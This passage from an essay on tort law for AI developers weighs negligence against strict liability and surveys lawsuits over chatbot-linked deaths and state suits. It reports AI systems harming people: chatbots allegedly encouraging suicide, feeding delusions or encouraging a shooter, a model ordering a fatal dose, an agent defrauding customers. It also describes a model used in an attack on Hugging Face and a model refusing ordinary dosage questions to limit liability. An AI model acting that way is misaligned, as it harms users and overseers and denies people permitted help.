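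Much depends on what counts as creating a risk, and Stapleton questioned whether the *Restatement*'s language of risk is clear and consistent. In a 2013 case before the Supreme Court of Iowa, a judge writing separately recalled that the court in *McCormick*, an earlier decision, had found no evidence of a defect in some electrical work. It had held that the defendant created no risk and so had no general duty. A company whose dam displaced a rival's more dangerous one could also argue that it had created no risk, and a court would then have to choose a baseline for judging whether it had.

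### Negligence or strict liability?

To win a negligence suit, a victim must show that the defendant had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. He points out that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them already. Most scholars who have written about AI liability prefer a stricter rule.

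Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, two of the scholars Ramakrishnan discusses, defend strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. One argument for the rule is that it is fair. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge wrote that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage, and that a machine whose earnings can't cover the damage should be suppressed. Under negligence, a careful builder whose dam fails can keep its profits without compensating the families of the people who drown. If Byrne is right that a builder wrongs the people its dam kills even when it was right to build, strict liability comes closer than negligence to what the builder morally owes.

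Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, although it can't charge for all the good it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds security flaws in software. Customers pay $2 million for it, and the repairs they make prevent $50 million of theft from people who pay the developer nothing. Criminals use the same model to steal $5 million. A strictly liable developer would lose $3 million and withdraw the model, leaving the public $45 million worse off. Under negligence, a court could count the $50 million in deciding whether the release was reasonable.

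However, the people the model protects may not be the people criminals use it to rob. A believer in constraints will see the developer as another Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans a different one, and will object more strongly if the losses are deaths. Ramakrishnan deliberately gives more attention to the good and bad effects on society than to justice between the two sides in a lawsuit. One of his reasons is that preventing a danger as large as a biological catastrophe may matter far more than fairness between them. He also thinks that both tort law and ordinary morality contain conflicting views about when fairness requires strict liability. He adds that even someone who cares only about rights could object to a rule that deprives third parties of tools they need to defend themselves.

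Weil answers that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer trains its model to respond to a particular question. If someone asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, a strictly liable developer does better when the model refuses, because the developer receives the subsidy either way. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and he doubts that any government could run one.

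Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would be difficult under present law, because courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The *Restatement* also excludes any activity in common usage. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, each will find it easier to argue that building them is not abnormal. Replaceability would then weaken the case for strict liability, which it shouldn't, because a practice doesn't become safer when more companies adopt it.

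Legislatures could change these rules, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they could draw a clear line. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much risk each ability carries and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which a negligence court would consider anyway. He also expects that once many models can mount cyberattacks, releasing one more may help defenders more than attackers. These are good reasons not to make developers strictly liable for everything a model might help someone do, but they are weaker against a statute that names a few abilities, such as designing pathogens, which the public gains little from having freely available.

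### Harm without a sale

Products liability makes companies that sell defective products pay for the injuries those products cause, in some cases without proof of carelessness. It would suit the case of the hospital whose hosted model orders a fatal dose. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and products liability normally requires a commercial sale or distribution. It would therefore not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, stolen weights, or many open-weight releases. Negligence can cover all of these because it applies to careless conduct of almost any kind.

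Most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had never sold to anyone. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it knowingly tested experimental technology without the necessary protection and monitoring, as TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has. Although the state brought the suit rather than a victim, the alleged fault is carelessness in testing, not a defect in something OpenAI sold.

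Other scholars would hold developers vicariously liable for their models, as employers are for wrongs their employees commit at work. This has some appeal when a model acts as an agent, but a court would first have to decide what counts as negligence by a machine. It could compare the model's conduct with what a careful person would have done or with what a better model would have done, and the two standards may lead to different results. Ramakrishnan prefers to ask whether the people who trained and released the model were careful. A 2025 California statute bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

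### Two changes and a warning

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law has gaps, because it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, or its chatbot to engage in sexual conversation with a child, the victim may have no claim against anybody. He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

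Ramakrishnan's second proposal makes carelessness easier to prove. A family whose relative received a fatal dose can show what the model did, but would struggle to show which step in its training went wrong. Under his "behavioural malfunction doctrine", a jury could find the developer careless based on proof that the model clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow similar inferences about some accidents that rarely happen without negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability for obvious malfunctions. A developer whose model gave a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would still be liable only if someone proved fault.

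Ramakrishnan thinks liability also creates a problem that neither change would solve. If a developer studies its model and finds that the model occasionally orders fatal doses, the study may help a victim sue. A developer that never looked can say it didn't know. A court might treat the failure to look as careless too, but the victim's lawyers would have to show what a test would have found. The public depends on developers to discover these dangers, so a rule that discourages them from looking could make people less safe.

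### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the question of duty

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming obsessed, according to the suit, with a chatbot based on a television character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the chatbot's design and lack of warnings to proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether the chatbot was a product remained open, though Ramakrishnan writes that the first court to rule on the issue favoured extending products liability to AI models. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle, before the court reached the merits, so the court never decided whether the company had caused the death.

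The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to block conversations about self-harm. If true, this supports the claim that OpenAI neglected an available precaution.

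OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blames Raine's improper use of the chatbot, in breach of its terms of service, and says that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't show that the chatbot made no difference, but the parents still have to prove that it did. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects the negligence claims in such cases to depend on causation and on their particular facts.

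On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge put all twelve suits on hold until a trial judge could take over. Grouping the cases did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to the users or caused their deaths. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the litigation as still unfolding.

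One of the twelve suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her. His estate has sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge let the estate's suit continue in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death and whether it caused the son's suicide are not necessarily the same question. Adams never chose to use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't blame her for misusing it, but her death also came about through her son's act.

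In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This defence presents OpenAI as a bystander to someone else's crime, like the company in Leave. The plaintiff's account is closer to Build, because she says OpenAI's own product contributed to the danger. If a court following the *Restatement* accepted her account, the lack of a general duty to rescue would not protect OpenAI.

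### When the harm comes first

Most of these suits began after somebody had died. Build was wrong from the start, if it was wrong at all, but a negligence suit requires an injury. States can sometimes act without waiting for an injured person to sue. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Even these suits concern a product already in use.

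The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but damages beyond what it can pay give it no further reason for care. Suppose the company in Build is worth $1 billion and a court would award $5 million for each death. A flood that killed 1,000 people would lead to $5 billion in damages, so a 1 in 100 chance of that flood has an expected cost of $50 million. The company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own expected cost is $10 million. Reinforcing the dam for $30 million would be worthwhile if it removed the danger, but the company would save money by leaving the dam as it was.

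If an AI system killed everyone, its developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue. Weil also argues for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. After a small accident, a court could use them to make a developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked. That works only if a small accident comes first and the developer can afford the award. Ramakrishnan concludes that public institutions or neutral experts need the power to check developers' precautions before anyone gets hurt.
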